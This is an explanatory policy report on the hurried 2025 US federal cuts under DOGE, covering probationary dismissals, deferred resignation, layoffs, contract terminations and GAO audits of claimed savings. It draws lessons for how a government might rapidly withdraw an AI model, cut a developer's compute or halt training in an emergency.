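# What fast government restructurings show about emergency action on AI

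## What were the fast restructurings, and what would an emergency AI intervention be?

In 2025 the administration of US President Donald Trump cut federal agencies, staff and programmes, often within days or weeks of deciding to, and then reversed many of the cuts. In June 2026 it ordered a company to withhold two highly capable AI models from foreign nationals, and both models went offline worldwide for 18 days. The 2025 cuts were far larger and left many more records, but the AI order is closer to what a government might do if it believed an AI system was about to cause serious harm. Here, an emergency AI intervention is a government order that officials carry out within hours or days to stop or limit an AI model, its computing hardware or its developer.

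### The Department of Government Efficiency

The Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, drove many of the cuts. It was never an actual department, which only Congress can create. Trump set it up by executive order, a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term. *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), the order's two-page text in the Federal Register, deals mostly with computer systems. Trump renamed an existing technology unit, the US Digital Service, as the US DOGE Service and moved it into a separate office within the White House organisation. Within the Service he created a temporary organisation that was to end on 4 July 2026. Agency heads had thirty days to form a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist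 and a lawyer, and they had to give DOGE access to their unclassified records and IT systems.

That order let DOGE's teams advise agency heads but not dismiss anyone. The agency heads kept the legal authority to hire and fire. Three weeks later, Trump gave the teams more influence over hiring. Under the White House's *Implementing The President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Workforce Optimization Initiative* (2025), an agency could not fill a career post that its DOGE team lead wanted left empty unless the agency head overruled the lead.

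DOGE was small for what it set out to do. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress, and GAO's *DOGE* (2026) identifies 206 people who held DOGE positions in the president's own offices between January 2025 and January 2026. The count excludes team members who worked only at the agencies. Trump described Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, as the leader of the whole effort, while a White House official described Musk as a senior adviser to the president. GAO could not establish what position Musk held before he left in May 2025, because the White House did not supply the records.

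### What a president can do without Congress

Congress creates agencies, sets their duties and funds them. The president appoints and supervises the people who run them. The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, says in *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) that a president can set priorities, choose how hard to enforce a law, and reassign duties that Congress gave to the president personally. Agency heads can often merge or move internal offices that no statute mentions. But no one in the executive branch can abolish an agency that Congress established by law, or give its statutory duties to another agency, without permission from Congress.

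The case law here is thin. The clearest example dates from 1973, when Richard Nixon's administration began closing the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency, on the grounds that the president's next budget contained no money for it. A federal court stopped the closure, holding that the agency's head could not simply discontinue programmes that Congress had told the agency to run until 1975 and had already funded for the current year.

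Presidents used to have a quicker way to reorganise the government. From 1932, Congress periodically let them submit plans, most of which took effect unless lawmakers voted them down. Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) counts more than 100 such plans. In 1983 the Supreme Court weakened the arrangement by ruling that Congress could not veto executive action without passing a law, and the authority lapsed in 1984. In February 2025, members of both houses introduced bills to revive it, but Congress had not passed one by December.

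So Trump had no special power to reorganize the government in 2025. His administration had only the ordinary powers of an employer and a buyer, which explains much about the form the cuts took. An administration can use those powers to remove most of an agency's staff even when it cannot lawfully abolish the agency. The US Agency for International Development, the foreign aid agency, had 4,895 employees in December 2024 and 258 in January 2026, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026).

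### Four ways to cut quickly

**Dismissing probationary employees.** A probationary employee is generally in the first year or two of a federal post. The group includes experienced staff who have just become supervisors or managers, as well as new recruits. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026) describes their job protections as limited, which made them the easiest people to remove. In January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, told agencies to identify these employees and decide whom to keep. Dismissals began in February. Before 2025, an agency deciding whether to keep a probationary employee had to consider whether the person's performance and conduct were unsatisfactory. In April Trump shifted the burden to employees, who must now show why keeping them serves the public interest.

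Two federal courts ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate dismissed employees, but higher courts put those orders on hold. In September 2025, seven months after the dismissals, one of the two courts ruled that OPM never had the authority to direct other agencies to dismiss their staff. The government appealed that ruling.

On 28 January, eight days after the inauguration, OPM's *Original Email to Employees* (2025) offered staff "deferred resignation", which meant agreeing to resign now and staying on the payroll until 30 September. A week later, *Legality of Deferred Resignation Program* (Ezell and Kloster, 2025), by OPM's acting director and general counsel, set out the terms. People who accepted would generally not have to work, could look for another job, would keep full pay and benefits, and would be safe from planned layoffs in the meantime.

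This was fast because managers did not choose who would leave, which was also its drawback. Agencies approved about 144,000 people in the first half of 2025, and about 129,000 eventually left under the programme. The number fell partly because some employees changed their minds, and partly because agencies withdrew some approvals after realising that a departure would leave a critical post vacant.

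**Reductions in force.** A reduction in force is the formal legal procedure for laying off federal employees when an agency reorganises or loses money or work. On 11 February 2025 Trump told agency heads to prepare for large ones. They were to start with offices that no statute requires, and with staff whom agencies do not usually treat as essential when government funding lapses. The order exempted law enforcement, immigration enforcement and public safety work, and agency heads could also exempt any position they considered necessary for national security. (Dismissals of probationary employees that same month nonetheless swept up staff who look after nuclear weapons.)

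A federal court paused these layoffs at about 20 agencies. In July the U.S. Supreme Court allowed them to go ahead in *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees* (2025), but expressed no view on whether any particular agency's plan was legal, so layoffs could begin before that question was settled. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but added that a president cannot restructure agencies against the instructions of Congress.

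**Ending contracts and grants.** These terminations reached people who did not work for the government. Officials can end a contract "for convenience", meaning the contractor has done nothing wrong. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) explains that the contracting officer sends a written notice with an effective date, and the contractor generally has a year to submit a settlement claim. The government then owes the contractor its costs so far, a reasonable profit on work already done, and the cost of settling with subcontractors. Grants usually end by written notice too, sometimes only because the award no longer fits the agency's priorities. Officials can also issue a stop-work order, an instruction to halt funded work at once, before deciding whether to end the award.

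DOGE published a running list of terminations, the Wall of Receipts, which by July 2026 included 13,440 contracts and 15,887 grants. DOGE moved quickly, and had reported 92 percent of the grant terminations and 65 percent of the contract terminations by April 2025. The totals are a rough guide at best, since GAO found that agencies had never terminated well over a thousand of the listed contracts.

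### How many people left

GAO asked the 24 largest agencies for staffing figures, and 22 replied. Together, those 22 lost 377,722 employees during 2025 and hired 127,360. Their combined workforce fell 11.3 percent, from about 2.27 million to 2.01 million. The Department of Homeland Security shrank by less than 1 percent and the Department of Education by 45.6 percent. These totals exclude losses at the foreign aid agency and the Small Business Administration, which did not reply.

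| How employees left the 22 agencies in 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other resignations and retirements | 172,527 | 45.7% |
| Deferred resignation | 128,589 | 34.0% |
| Other dismissals, including expired temporary jobs | 39,848 | 10.5% |
| Early retirement linked to layoffs or reorganisation | 10,243 | 2.7% |
| Dismissal during a probationary period | 6,697 | 1.8% |
| Reduction in force | 6,331 | 1.7% |
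| Resignation or retirement in place of dismissal or demotion | 2,235 | 0.6% |
| Transfers, deaths and everything else | 11,252 | 3.0% |

The dismissals of probationary staff and the formal layoffs together make up about 3.5 percent of departures. Roughly ten times as many people left through deferred resignation. The total of 377,722 departures overstates the effect of the cuts, because the largest row in the table includes people who retired or changed jobs, as some do every year. The probationary row probably understates the number of dismissals, since it may well miss people who received a dismissal notice and then got their jobs back.

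About 65 percent of the departures came in the second half of the year, when the deferred resignations took effect. The email took a day to send, but the full loss of staff didn't show up until eight months later.

The main dates were these:

- **20 January 2025:** Trump creates DOGE.
- **28 January:** OPM emails the resignation offer.
- **February:** Agencies start dismissing probationary employees. Trump orders preparations for mass layoffs, and DOGE begins to publish its list of terminations.
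- **May:** Musk leaves.
- **8 July:** The Supreme Court lets the layoff order proceed.
- **30 September:** Most deferred resignations have taken effect.
- **12 November:** Congress blocks further reductions in force until 30 January 2026 and cancels those begun since 1 October.
- **4 July 2026:** DOGE's temporary organisation reaches its end date.

Accounts differ on whether DOGE stopped operating before its formal end. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said in November 2025 that DOGE no longer existed (Reuters, *Exclusive-DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter*, 2025), but two federal employees told Fortune (2025) the following month that its work was continuing. *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (Mion, 2026) reported that, when the formal end came, DOGE claimed savings of $215 billion, far short of its original goals. The wider US DOGE Service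 has no end date and outlived the temporary organisation. In April 2026, one of the Service's officials told the government technology news site FedScoop that it was adding staff.

### What an AI order would act on

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a program that gradually adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Running a finished model for users is called serving.

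Training and serving a model both need compute, meaning the chips and the data centres that house them. Training a frontier model takes an enormous concentration of compute for weeks or months. Serving one copy takes far less, but serving millions of customers at once takes a lot in total.

A government might want to intervene because criminals or a hostile state are using a model to do damage, or because it fears a loss of control, where people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system that acts on its own. It could intervene in three main ways.

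**Ordering a model withdrawn from users.** The developer stops serving the model, either to everyone or to some group such as foreign nationals, as in the June 2026 order. The weights stay where they are, so the developer can in principle restore access later. For the same reason, withdrawal doesn't stop use inside the company or affect copies that others already hold.

Officials could **cut off a developer's compute** by ordering a cloud company to close the developer's account, having a data centre powered down, or stopping the supply of new chips, for instance through an export control, which requires a government licence before a technology may go to foreign countries or persons. Cutting power stops a data centre immediately, but a developer that can't buy new chips can still use the ones it has. A partial cut might end a training run but leave enough compute to serve a dangerous model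 that already exists. Any other customers sharing the hardware would also lose service.

An emergency intervention could halt training or close a laboratory. Developers can usually resume a paused run because they save copies of a model as they train it. Closing the laboratory is a much bigger step, because the departing staff would include those who guard the weights and those who understand how the model behaves, and somebody would have to take custody of the files.

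An emergency AI intervention would also have a different legal basis from the 2025 cuts. Trump could act quickly against agencies because the government employed the staff and paid the contractors. An AI laboratory is a private company, so officials need a law that allows them to shut down its product.

Still, the two kinds of action are similar enough to be worth comparing. In both, the executive branch issues an order and officials hurry to carry it out on a system the government only partly understands. The 2025 cuts were meant to shrink the government and save money, while an AI order would be meant to prevent harm, possibly irreparable harm. Slower cuts would have left some spending in place for longer, but a slow response to a real AI emergency could come too late. The targets also differ, since a model, unlike an agency, can be copied onto another computer. The question is how much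 a government can learn from the hurried agency cuts about stopping an AI system quickly.

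## How did hurried cuts go wrong?

Many of the mistakes in the 2025 cuts came from how officials decided whom and what to cut. At the nuclear weapons agency, they picked staff to cut by a rule unrelated to the work. At the government's education research office, they made cuts without asking the person in charge. At the health department, they sent layoff notices to hundreds of employees they had meant to keep.

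### Selecting by the wrong rule

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, looks after America's nuclear warheads. Its 2,000 federal employees manage more than 55,000 contractors, according to *NNSA Workers Fired, Rehired* (Flatoff, 2025). Some of the federal employees plan for emergencies at the sites, inspect the contractors' work or write requirements for the contractors who build weapons, so a single departure can remove a check on many other people's work.

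On 27 January 2025, a week after the inauguration, the agency received a list of about 300 of its probationary employees, according to a letter it later sent to Senator Edward Markey (NNSA, 2025). They worked in every part of the agency. Some were new to government, while others had long careers and had just been promoted.

Managers had two hours to appeal the cuts, the Washington Post's Halper and Natanson reported in *How DOGE detonated a crisis at a highly sensitive nuclear weapons agency*. They got 200 characters to explain why each job mattered, according to NPR's *Trump firings cause chaos at agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons* (2025). Staff had expected the agency to be exempt because the administration's memos on cutting the workforce made an exception for national security, but on 7 February managers learned that it would not be. The administration then rejected most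 requests to spare individuals. A source told CNN (2025) that the only probationary staff it exempted were those in the office that moves nuclear weapons around the country.

It is only partly clear who made the decision. Halper and Natanson wrote that leaders at the Energy Department compiled a list of everyone they could dismiss and then dismissed most of them. The dismissal letters cited instructions from OPM, the central personnel agency. One of CNN's sources said political appointees told the department's career personnel staff to give poor performance as the reason, and that two of those staff resigned in frustration. CNN's sources thought the officials responsible didn't know that NNSA oversees nuclear weapons. But an NNSA official told the Post there had been "an active decision" to treat the posts as not critical to national security. The public record doesn't settle whether the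 cause was ignorance or bad judgement, which would call for different remedies.

The dismissals of nuclear weapons workers came on Thursday 13 February. Managers told scores of people verbally, and many had to clear their desks on the spot. Some received a letter late that night and lost their work email minutes later, while others never got a letter. Some lost their email before they knew they had been dismissed, then found they were locked out of their offices on Friday morning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration tries to bring back fired nuclear weapons workers*. About 30 percent of the cuts fell on Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. At the Los Alamos laboratory, the radiation manager, the emergency preparedness manager and the fire protection engineer all received termination letters.

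By Friday morning members of Congress were calling Energy Secretary Chris Wright. They included Republicans from Tennessee, which has a large weapons plant. The department told supervisors to stop passing on dismissal notices and to let people keep their badges. Late that night NNSA's acting head, Teresa Robbins, rescinded all but 28 of the dismissals.

Carrying out the reversal took longer. Managers got the list of people to recall after 6 pm on Friday, at the start of a holiday weekend, as Nilsen and Marsh reported in *Trump officials struggled to reinstate nuclear weapons staff after firing hundreds*. The department had already shut off those employees' email and government phones. NNSA's personnel office had played no part in the dismissals, so managers had to find private contact details themselves. The agency emailed its remaining staff to ask for help, according to the Washington Examiner's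 *Nuclear agency struggles to contact fired employees* (2025). Some people learned from the newspaper that they had their jobs back, and others were unsure whether they wanted to return.

Accounts differ widely on how many people the department dismissed.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it appears to count |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 350 | Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times | Everyone dismissed on the Thursday |
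| 314 | Halper and Natanson | Everyone dismissed on the Thursday |
| 177 | NNSA | Termination notices |
| Fewer than 50 | The Energy Department | People still dismissed after the reversal |
| 27 | NNSA | Dismissals still in force on 21 February |

The department's figure seems to be so low because it leaves out everyone the department took back. In a statement to NPR that Sunday, NNSA said fewer than 50 people were "ultimately" dismissed. The gap between 177 notices and more than 300 dismissals is harder to explain, but probably many people heard that they had lost their jobs and never received a letter. That would fit both NPR's reporting and the Friday instruction to stop sending notices.

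The department also said that the dismissed staff mostly did administrative and clerical work. That is roughly true of the 27 who stayed dismissed. Most were analysts, finance staff, press officers and the like, though two were engineers. The department's claim is a poor description of the specialists it had called back.

NNSA's letter to Markey also said officials had evaluated each post for its immediate effect on national security and public safety. If they did this before sending the notices, they changed their minds on 150 of the 177 (85 percent) almost immediately. It seems more likely that they did the real evaluation afterwards.

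Probationary status was a convenient rule for cutting staff because officials could look it up and the people it covered had weak legal protection. But the cuts fell hardest where NNSA had most recently decided that it needed people. The agency had been hiring deliberately because it had gone from one stockpile modernisation programme to seven. A growing agency has many new employees, and every time it promotes a good engineer to supervisor, it puts another experienced person on probation.

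There was a case for reforming NNSA. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the Post that the agency was failing, and other critics complained of red tape and weapons programmes that ran late and over budget. The dismissals did nothing about those complaints, because nobody had considered them when choosing whom to dismiss.

Michigan Public's *After mass layoffs, some federal agencies are trying to bring employees back* quotes a television interview in which Wright admitted that he had "probably moved a little too quickly" but said the department had fixed its mistakes in less than 24 hours. His account fairly describes the decision to reverse course. Nilsen and Marsh found no immediate evidence that the dismissals had compromised the agency's mission.

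But the quick fix depended on powerful people noticing. Halper and Natanson describe a less publicized cut in the same department, at the office that cleans up old nuclear weapons sites. According to one employee, the office lost four of its 11 specialists in preventing stored radioactive material from starting an accidental chain reaction. A former official said the department had not brought back dozens of the office's dismissed workers. Leaving the specialists' jobs empty sounds at least as risky as leaving some NNSA jobs empty.

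NNSA's staffing problems continued after the recall. By 20 February, 153 of its employees had asked to take deferred resignation. The agency could exempt whole categories of posts, but it couldn't turn down an individual whose skills it needed. In October 2026, Newhouse's *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* reported GAO's finding that NNSA had lost more staff than it had recently gained. The agency had also cut back its oversight of nuclear material security. Voluntary departures and the government's hiring freeze probably did more of this damage than the February 2025 dismissals, since most of the people dismissed got their jobs back.

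### Not asking the people who knew

The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the Department of Education, evaluates federal programmes, funds research and collects national statistics on schools. It had 192 staff in January 2025, and a year later 170 of them had left. GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, published in December 2026, describes how this happened.

The department cut contracts first. Starting in February 2025, it ended 108 of them, including some for studies that the law requires. Department officials told GAO that they had not consulted the institute's acting director. The institute later reviewed the cancelled contracts and identified those it needed to reinstate, renegotiate or replace to meet legal deadlines or avoid gaps in continuing work. The acting director could have started this review in February, before the department cancelled any contracts.

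In March the department sent layoff notices to 141 of the institute's staff, including 64 research analysts and 50 statisticians. It had decided that 20 people were enough to perform the institute's legal duties. GAO found that neither the department nor the institute produced any documentation or analysis to support that number. The institute's statistics centre went from 104 staff in January 2025 to three after the layoffs, according to KQED's *Chaos and Confusion as the Statistics Arm of the Education Department*. By January 2026 it had 12.

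The institute began to rebuild in September 2025 after finding that it lacked skills it needed. It has since hired at least nine people, at least seven of whom it had laid off. It has also advertised at least 12 more jobs, several of which had existed before the layoffs. GAO concluded that when the department made the cuts, it "did not understand" what staff the institute needed.

Nine hires are a small correction to 170 departures, as a defender of the cuts could reasonably point out. That defense would be stronger if the institute had settled on a smaller role and staffed itself to match, but GAO found that it had neither a strategic vision nor a workforce plan. The nine hires and 12 advertised jobs also add 21 posts to the department's original estimate of 20, roughly doubling it.

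Officials who want to cut quickly have a reason not to consult managers. Managers seldom volunteer their own staff for cuts, and those at NNSA pleaded to keep theirs. A department that accepted every such plea could cut very little. But the department could have asked the acting director narrower questions, such as which contracts supported work required by law and when the next deadlines fell. Lawyers could have checked the answers against the statute.

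The Education Department's Office of Inspector General counted at least 1,579 departures from a staff of 3,902 by the end of March 2025, although the department did not give the office everything it requested. Higher Ed Dive reported from the same review that 13 regional civil rights offices and sub-offices, whose duties had included investigating complaints against schools and colleges, had no employees left.

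### Clerical error

In October 2025 much of the federal government closed because Congress had not passed a funding bill. On 2 October Trump met the White House budget director, Russell Vought, to discuss layoffs. Agencies began sending layoff notices on 10 October, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which had just under 80,000 employees, sent its notices that day.

About 1,300 of these notices went to staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Roughly 700 of the recipients soon got another message saying that the first was a mistake. These figures come from the employees' union, quoted by Swenson and Aleccia (2025) in *Hundreds of CDC 'disease detectives' fired—then reinstated—in mass layoffs*, but the government's own numbers support them. On 14 October the health department's personnel chief, Thomas Nagy, told a federal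 court that the department had sent about 1,760 notices when it intended to send 982, so about 778, or 44 percent, were mistakes. NOTUS, a news site, obtained a breakdown showing that 596 of the intended layoffs were at the CDC, so about 700 of the agency's 1,300 notices were errors. The department later withdrew a few more, and Nagy (2025) gave the court a new total of 954 in *Declaration of Thomas J. Nagy Jr*.

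The official explanation changed over the first few days. *HHS reverses hundreds of CDC layoffs*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a senior official first said a "technical correction" had fixed some incorrect notifications. A health department official then blamed a coding error in the notices. Nagy, in a sworn statement, attributed the mistake to "data discrepancies and processing errors". None of these explanations specifies which data were wrong, or why nobody noticed that the department was about to send almost twice as many notices as intended.

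Some of the recipients were doing urgent work. *Mistaken Layoff Notices Corrected*, by Goodman and Tirrell, reports that they included Athalia Christie, who was running the measles response in the worst year for the disease since the US declared it eliminated 25 years earlier. Officers of the Epidemic Intelligence Service, whom the CDC sends to investigate outbreaks, also got notices.

Personnel offices would normally catch mistakes like these, but they were struggling too. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the CDC had sent its human resources staff home for the shutdown, then called them back to lay off colleagues, including members of their own team. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on federal management, told FedScoop that the wrong notices pointed to a lack of human resources capacity.

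The health department also had plenty of warning. It had laid off about 10,000 people that April, and its spokesperson blamed errors in those layoffs on inaccurate data from "multiple, siloed HR divisions". MedTech Dive reported that former employees sued, alleging that their notices often gave the wrong performance ratings. The Transmitter's *Coding error caused layoffs at National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke* found that the department had to tell 30 laid-off researchers and other staff, including 11 heads of laboratories, to return to work immediately.

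Other departments also gave the court unreliable layoff counts, and for several days the government couldn't say accurately how many people it was laying off. Homeland Security's count fell from 176 to 54 within days, and the Treasury's from 1,446 to 1,377. An official at the White House budget office explained that the situation was "fluid and rapidly evolving".

Still, this was the easiest of the errors to correct. A layoff notice gives 60 days' warning, as Bloomberg Government's *Health Department Accidentally Laid Off Nearly 800 Workers* (2025) noted, so the department could truthfully say that the people it had notified by mistake had never left. Congress cancelled even the intended layoffs a month later. The probationary staff at NNSA had no such notice period, and an emergency order to stop an AI system couldn't give 60 days' warning either.

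### Cutting before analysing

Evidence from the Department of Defense, the government's largest employer, suggests that skipping the analysis was common. The department lost more than 78,000 civilian staff in 2025, about 10 percent of the total. The law requires it to analyse the likely effects of cuts to its civilian workforce, including those on readiness, workload and lethality, before making them. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that it had not done so consistently.

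Much of the reduction came from methods that didn't start with deciding which jobs to cut. The department approved about 53,200 deferred resignations. Because of a hiring freeze, it also hired about 59,500 fewer people than in recent years. Officials reported some early benefits, including better organisation, but also strained capacity.

GAO looked closely at 14 parts of the department and found that 11 had done some analysis for reductions planned between 2023 and 2025. But the department had never told them when or how to do it, and some had not done it consistently. The weakness therefore existed before 2025, so haste can't be the whole explanation. Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* names three offices that failed to give Congress the required explanation of cuts in the 2026 budget request, including the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works to counter weapons of mass destruction.

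GAO also found that the department had no plan to collect lessons from the 2025 reductions. The department agreed that it should make one. Without such a plan, officials preparing the next round of cuts will have little idea which of the 2025 cuts did harm.

GAO found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was also operating without a strategic workforce plan, according to *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response* (Newhouse, 2026).

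### What the lists left out

Officials in a hurry worked from lists of personnel and contracts. These can show an employee's start date, job title and office, or a contract's supplier and price, but they are unlikely to show that one engineer handles fire protection at a nuclear laboratory, or that a cancelled contract was paying for a study that Congress requires. Managers and staff know these things, but the officials giving the orders often didn't ask them or took little notice of the answers. Nick Bednar, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told NPR that many political appointees don't know what the programmes they are cutting are designed to do, and that "things break almost immediately when these employees leave."

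Some of the people in charge expected mistakes and accepted them. "We are moving fast, so we will make mistakes," Elon Musk said in February 2025, promising to fix them quickly. According to a news report on the April layoffs, *Lawsuit: DOGE, HHS used "hopelessly error-ridden" data to fire 10,000 workers*, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the plan agreed with DOGE had always assumed that about 20 percent of the cuts would need reversing. This approach can be sensible if the mistakes are few, minor and easy to spot. If checking every job in advance would take a year, it might be better to cut first and rehire the people whose absence causes trouble.

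In the worst cases, though, far more than 20 percent of the cuts were mistakes. The health department withdrew 44 percent of its October notices within days, and NNSA withdrew 85 percent of its own. Those cases became famous because they went so badly, so they don't show the typical rate. A more general problem is that a policy of fixing whatever breaks will miss mistakes that are hard to spot. Members of Congress noticed within hours when the government dismissed the people who inspect nuclear weapons, but the institute that had lost most of its education statisticians took about six months to start rehiring.

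An order to stop an AI system might avoid some of these errors. Naming one model is much simpler than choosing among two million employees, so officials are less likely to pick the wrong target. But they could easily miss who depends on it. The June 2026 order restricted access by nationality. Like probationary status, nationality is easy to write into an order but reveals little about what people are doing. A list of data centres to power down wouldn't show which customers were running something essential there. The government would also know less about those customers than it knew about its own staff, because the developer and the cloud companies hold the customer records.

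Even a few hours would be enough to ask those companies what would stop working. NNSA's managers had two hours to explain which of their staff mattered, and the administration rejected most of their explanations. It then reinstated most of the dismissed staff.

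## What was undone, and what did the cuts save or cost?

People who defended the 2025 cuts could answer stories like these by arguing that slow reform had already failed. Presidents had promised a leaner government for decades. The usual process of studies, consultation and budget proposals gives every office, contractor and member of Congress with something to lose enough time to protect it. Congress had let the president's power to reorganise agencies quickly lapse in 1984 and never renewed it. A president with four years in office might reasonably conclude that cuts would happen fast or not at all, and that it was sensible to make them, accept some mistakes and repair the worst ones.

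The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump races to fix a big mistake* (2025), a reprinted Washington Post report, quotes an unnamed White House official who said Trump had come to Washington determined to streamline the government. The official admitted that agencies had dismissed some people they shouldn't have, and said the agencies were working to bring critical employees back.

The federal workforce shrank by roughly 216,000 people, according to ABC News' *Federal government paid employees $9.5 billion not to work in 2025* (2026). Figures that 22 large agencies gave GAO imply a fall of about 250,000. An agency that leaves a post empty saves the salary every year. As an illustration, if each lost employee had cost $100,000 a year, 216,000 fewer employees would save about $22 billion annually.

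Officials said some offices had managed without the staff they lost. The Education Department's Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints of discrimination in schools and colleges. For most of 2025, the department barred about half of the office's staff from working. Officials said the office still kept up with its workload and met its mission, according to GAO's *Department of Education Office for Civil Rights* (2026).

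### The Wall of Receipts

DOGE's evidence of savings was the Wall of Receipts, its public list of terminated contracts, grants and leases. By July 2026 the listed savings totaled $110 billion. DOGE claimed $215 billion in total savings, which also included workforce reductions, asset sales, interest savings and other items not on the list.

GAO spent 14 months checking the list. Its auditors matched entries to the government's procurement database, its public spending website and the lease records of the General Services Administration, which rents offices for other agencies. They tried to reproduce DOGE's numbers, first with the formula on DOGE's website and then with alternatives. They also studied 21 defence and health contracts in detail, using agency files and interviews. DOGE did not answer their questions.

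| Type of award | Savings DOGE reported | What GAO could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | $61.0 billion | $26.4 billion relates to contracts that agencies ended at least in part |
| Grants | $49.2 billion | GAO could reproduce DOGE's figures for $1.9 billion |
| Leases | $113 million | Savings of $31.8 million, before moving costs and termination fees |

The right-hand column is not a corrected total. For contracts, the $26.4 billion is evidence only that terminations happened, and the savings could be smaller. For grants, GAO could not verify how DOGE had calculated 96 percent of the reported savings. DOGE's formula requires the total value of each grant, which the public spending data don't include. GAO said it could not tell whether the reported amounts were too high or too low.

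Another $27.4 billion of the contract savings came from contracts with no recorded termination, and GAO could not identify the contracts behind the last $7.2 billion. Some contracts may have been terminated without being recorded, because the foreign aid agency lost so many staff that nobody updated the records of several thousand contracts. Even excluding that agency, contracts with no recorded termination account for 39 percent of the claimed contract savings.

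One of them was a Defense Health Agency contract for computer support at more than 700 military treatment facilities. DOGE claimed $1.76 billion for ending it, according to Defense News (2026). DOGE had picked the contract for termination but agreed to leave it alone after defence officials met with DOGE and explained what the contractor did. The agency cut no work and took back no money, yet the claim stayed on the list. The meeting prevented a mistake because the people who knew the work got a hearing before the cut, which the acting director of the education research institute never got.

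DOGE's formula for contract savings is a more general problem. It takes the most the government could spend on a contract, including optional extensions, and subtracts what the government has committed so far. If an agency signs a contract with a $10 million ceiling, commits $4 million and then ends the contract, the formula gives a saving of $6 million, even if the agency never meant to spend the rest. The formula also leaves out whatever the government owes the contractor for stopping early. GAO could match the formula to only 28 percent of the claimed contract savings, so DOGE must often have used some other method.

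DOGE, for example, reported saving $4 billion on a ten-year Air Force contract to modernise computer systems at more than 187 sites. The Air Force had lowered the contract's ceiling by $3.75 billion, from $12.5 billion, but had not terminated anything. An official who helped plan the contract told GAO that the original ceiling was based on extensive analysis of the Air Force's needs, and that the Air Force could raise it again and probably would if the money ran short.

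In another case, the Air Force removed more than $28 million of optional work from a contract it managed for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. It then extended the contract by six months and, without competition, gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract to do the same work. A senior Air Force contracting official told GAO that this approach can raise costs, for instance if the contractor negotiates higher labour rates.

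DOGE reported $7.5 billion in savings on the 21 contracts that GAO studied closely. GAO found that agencies had taken back $77.8 million, or about 1 percent of that. The sample is too small to apply that percentage to DOGE's whole list, and the lower contract ceilings may still prevent some future spending. DOGE also left some money out of its reported savings, such as the roughly $50 million that the health department took back from an old COVID-19 testing contract.

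GAO's *DHS Contracts* (2026) likewise concludes that the Department of Homeland Security's contract terminations will avoid less spending than the department said. In one example from the audit, reported by FedScoop, the department partly ended a technology contract worth nearly $167 million so far, then spent more than $48 million on continuing work.

The payroll savings therefore look much more solid than the contract savings. They were also what the administration paid most visibly to get.

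### Paying people not to work

In September 2026, GAO estimated that agencies spent $9.5 billion in 2025 on salaries for all employees on administrative leave, which excuses them from work on full pay. About $6.7 billion of this went to people waiting to leave under deferred resignation, the programme that let staff resign in early 2025 and stay on the payroll until the autumn. News reports used both figures.

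That leaves $2.8 billion for everything else. GAO described the 2025 total as a sixfold increase on 2023, which implies that agencies spent about $1.6 billion in that more ordinary year. So probably more than half of the $2.8 billion was normal spending, and some of the rest went to people whom agencies had sent home while trying to lay them off.

The estimate draws on payroll data from 76 agencies that employ about 95 percent of the civilian workforce, according to *Thanks to DOGE, Federal Employees Got Paid Billions to Not Work* (Jeyaretnam, 2026). It may be too high, because agencies sometimes recorded public holidays as administrative leave. OPM designed the programme but doesn't know its actual cost, because agencies recorded the leave together with other kinds.

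Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, put the cost of deferred resignation much higher, at $11.1 billion to $15.1 billion through March 2026. The longer period can't explain much of the gap, because most participants had left the payroll by the end of September 2025. GAO's figure is probably better because it uses the payroll providers' time and attendance records. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Buyouts Paid $11 Billion for Not Working, Report Says* includes the reply that criticism of the short-term cost overlooks longer-term effects.

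That reply is partly right. The government would have paid most of these people anyway if they had kept working, so the $6.7 billion mainly measures work it paid for and didn't get. It was extra spending only for people who would have left soon without the offer. At the illustrative $100,000 a head, the roughly 129,000 people who left this way would have cost $12.9 billion a year, so leaving their posts empty would save more than $6.7 billion in a little over six months. The savings would be smaller if agencies refilled the posts or paid contractors to do the work, and they don't include the value of the work itself. OPM can't calculate the long-term savings properly without knowing the short-term cost.

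### The civil rights office

The cuts to the Office for Civil Rights are harder to defend. In March 2025 the Education Department sent layoff notices to 299 of the office's roughly 575 staff and closed seven of its 12 regional offices. On 21 March it put the 299 on paid leave and barred them from working. It planned to end their employment in June.

A federal court blocked the department's layoffs in May, and in June a separate order protected the civil rights staff. The Supreme Court suspended the May order in July, but the June order stayed in force. The department brought 85 people back in September. At the end of that month an appeals court suspended the June order, and the department soon sent the 85 home again. In October it sent layoff notices to another 137 people, which would have left the office with about 60 staff. In December it began recalling the people it had put on leave in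 March, and in January 2026 it cancelled the layoffs.

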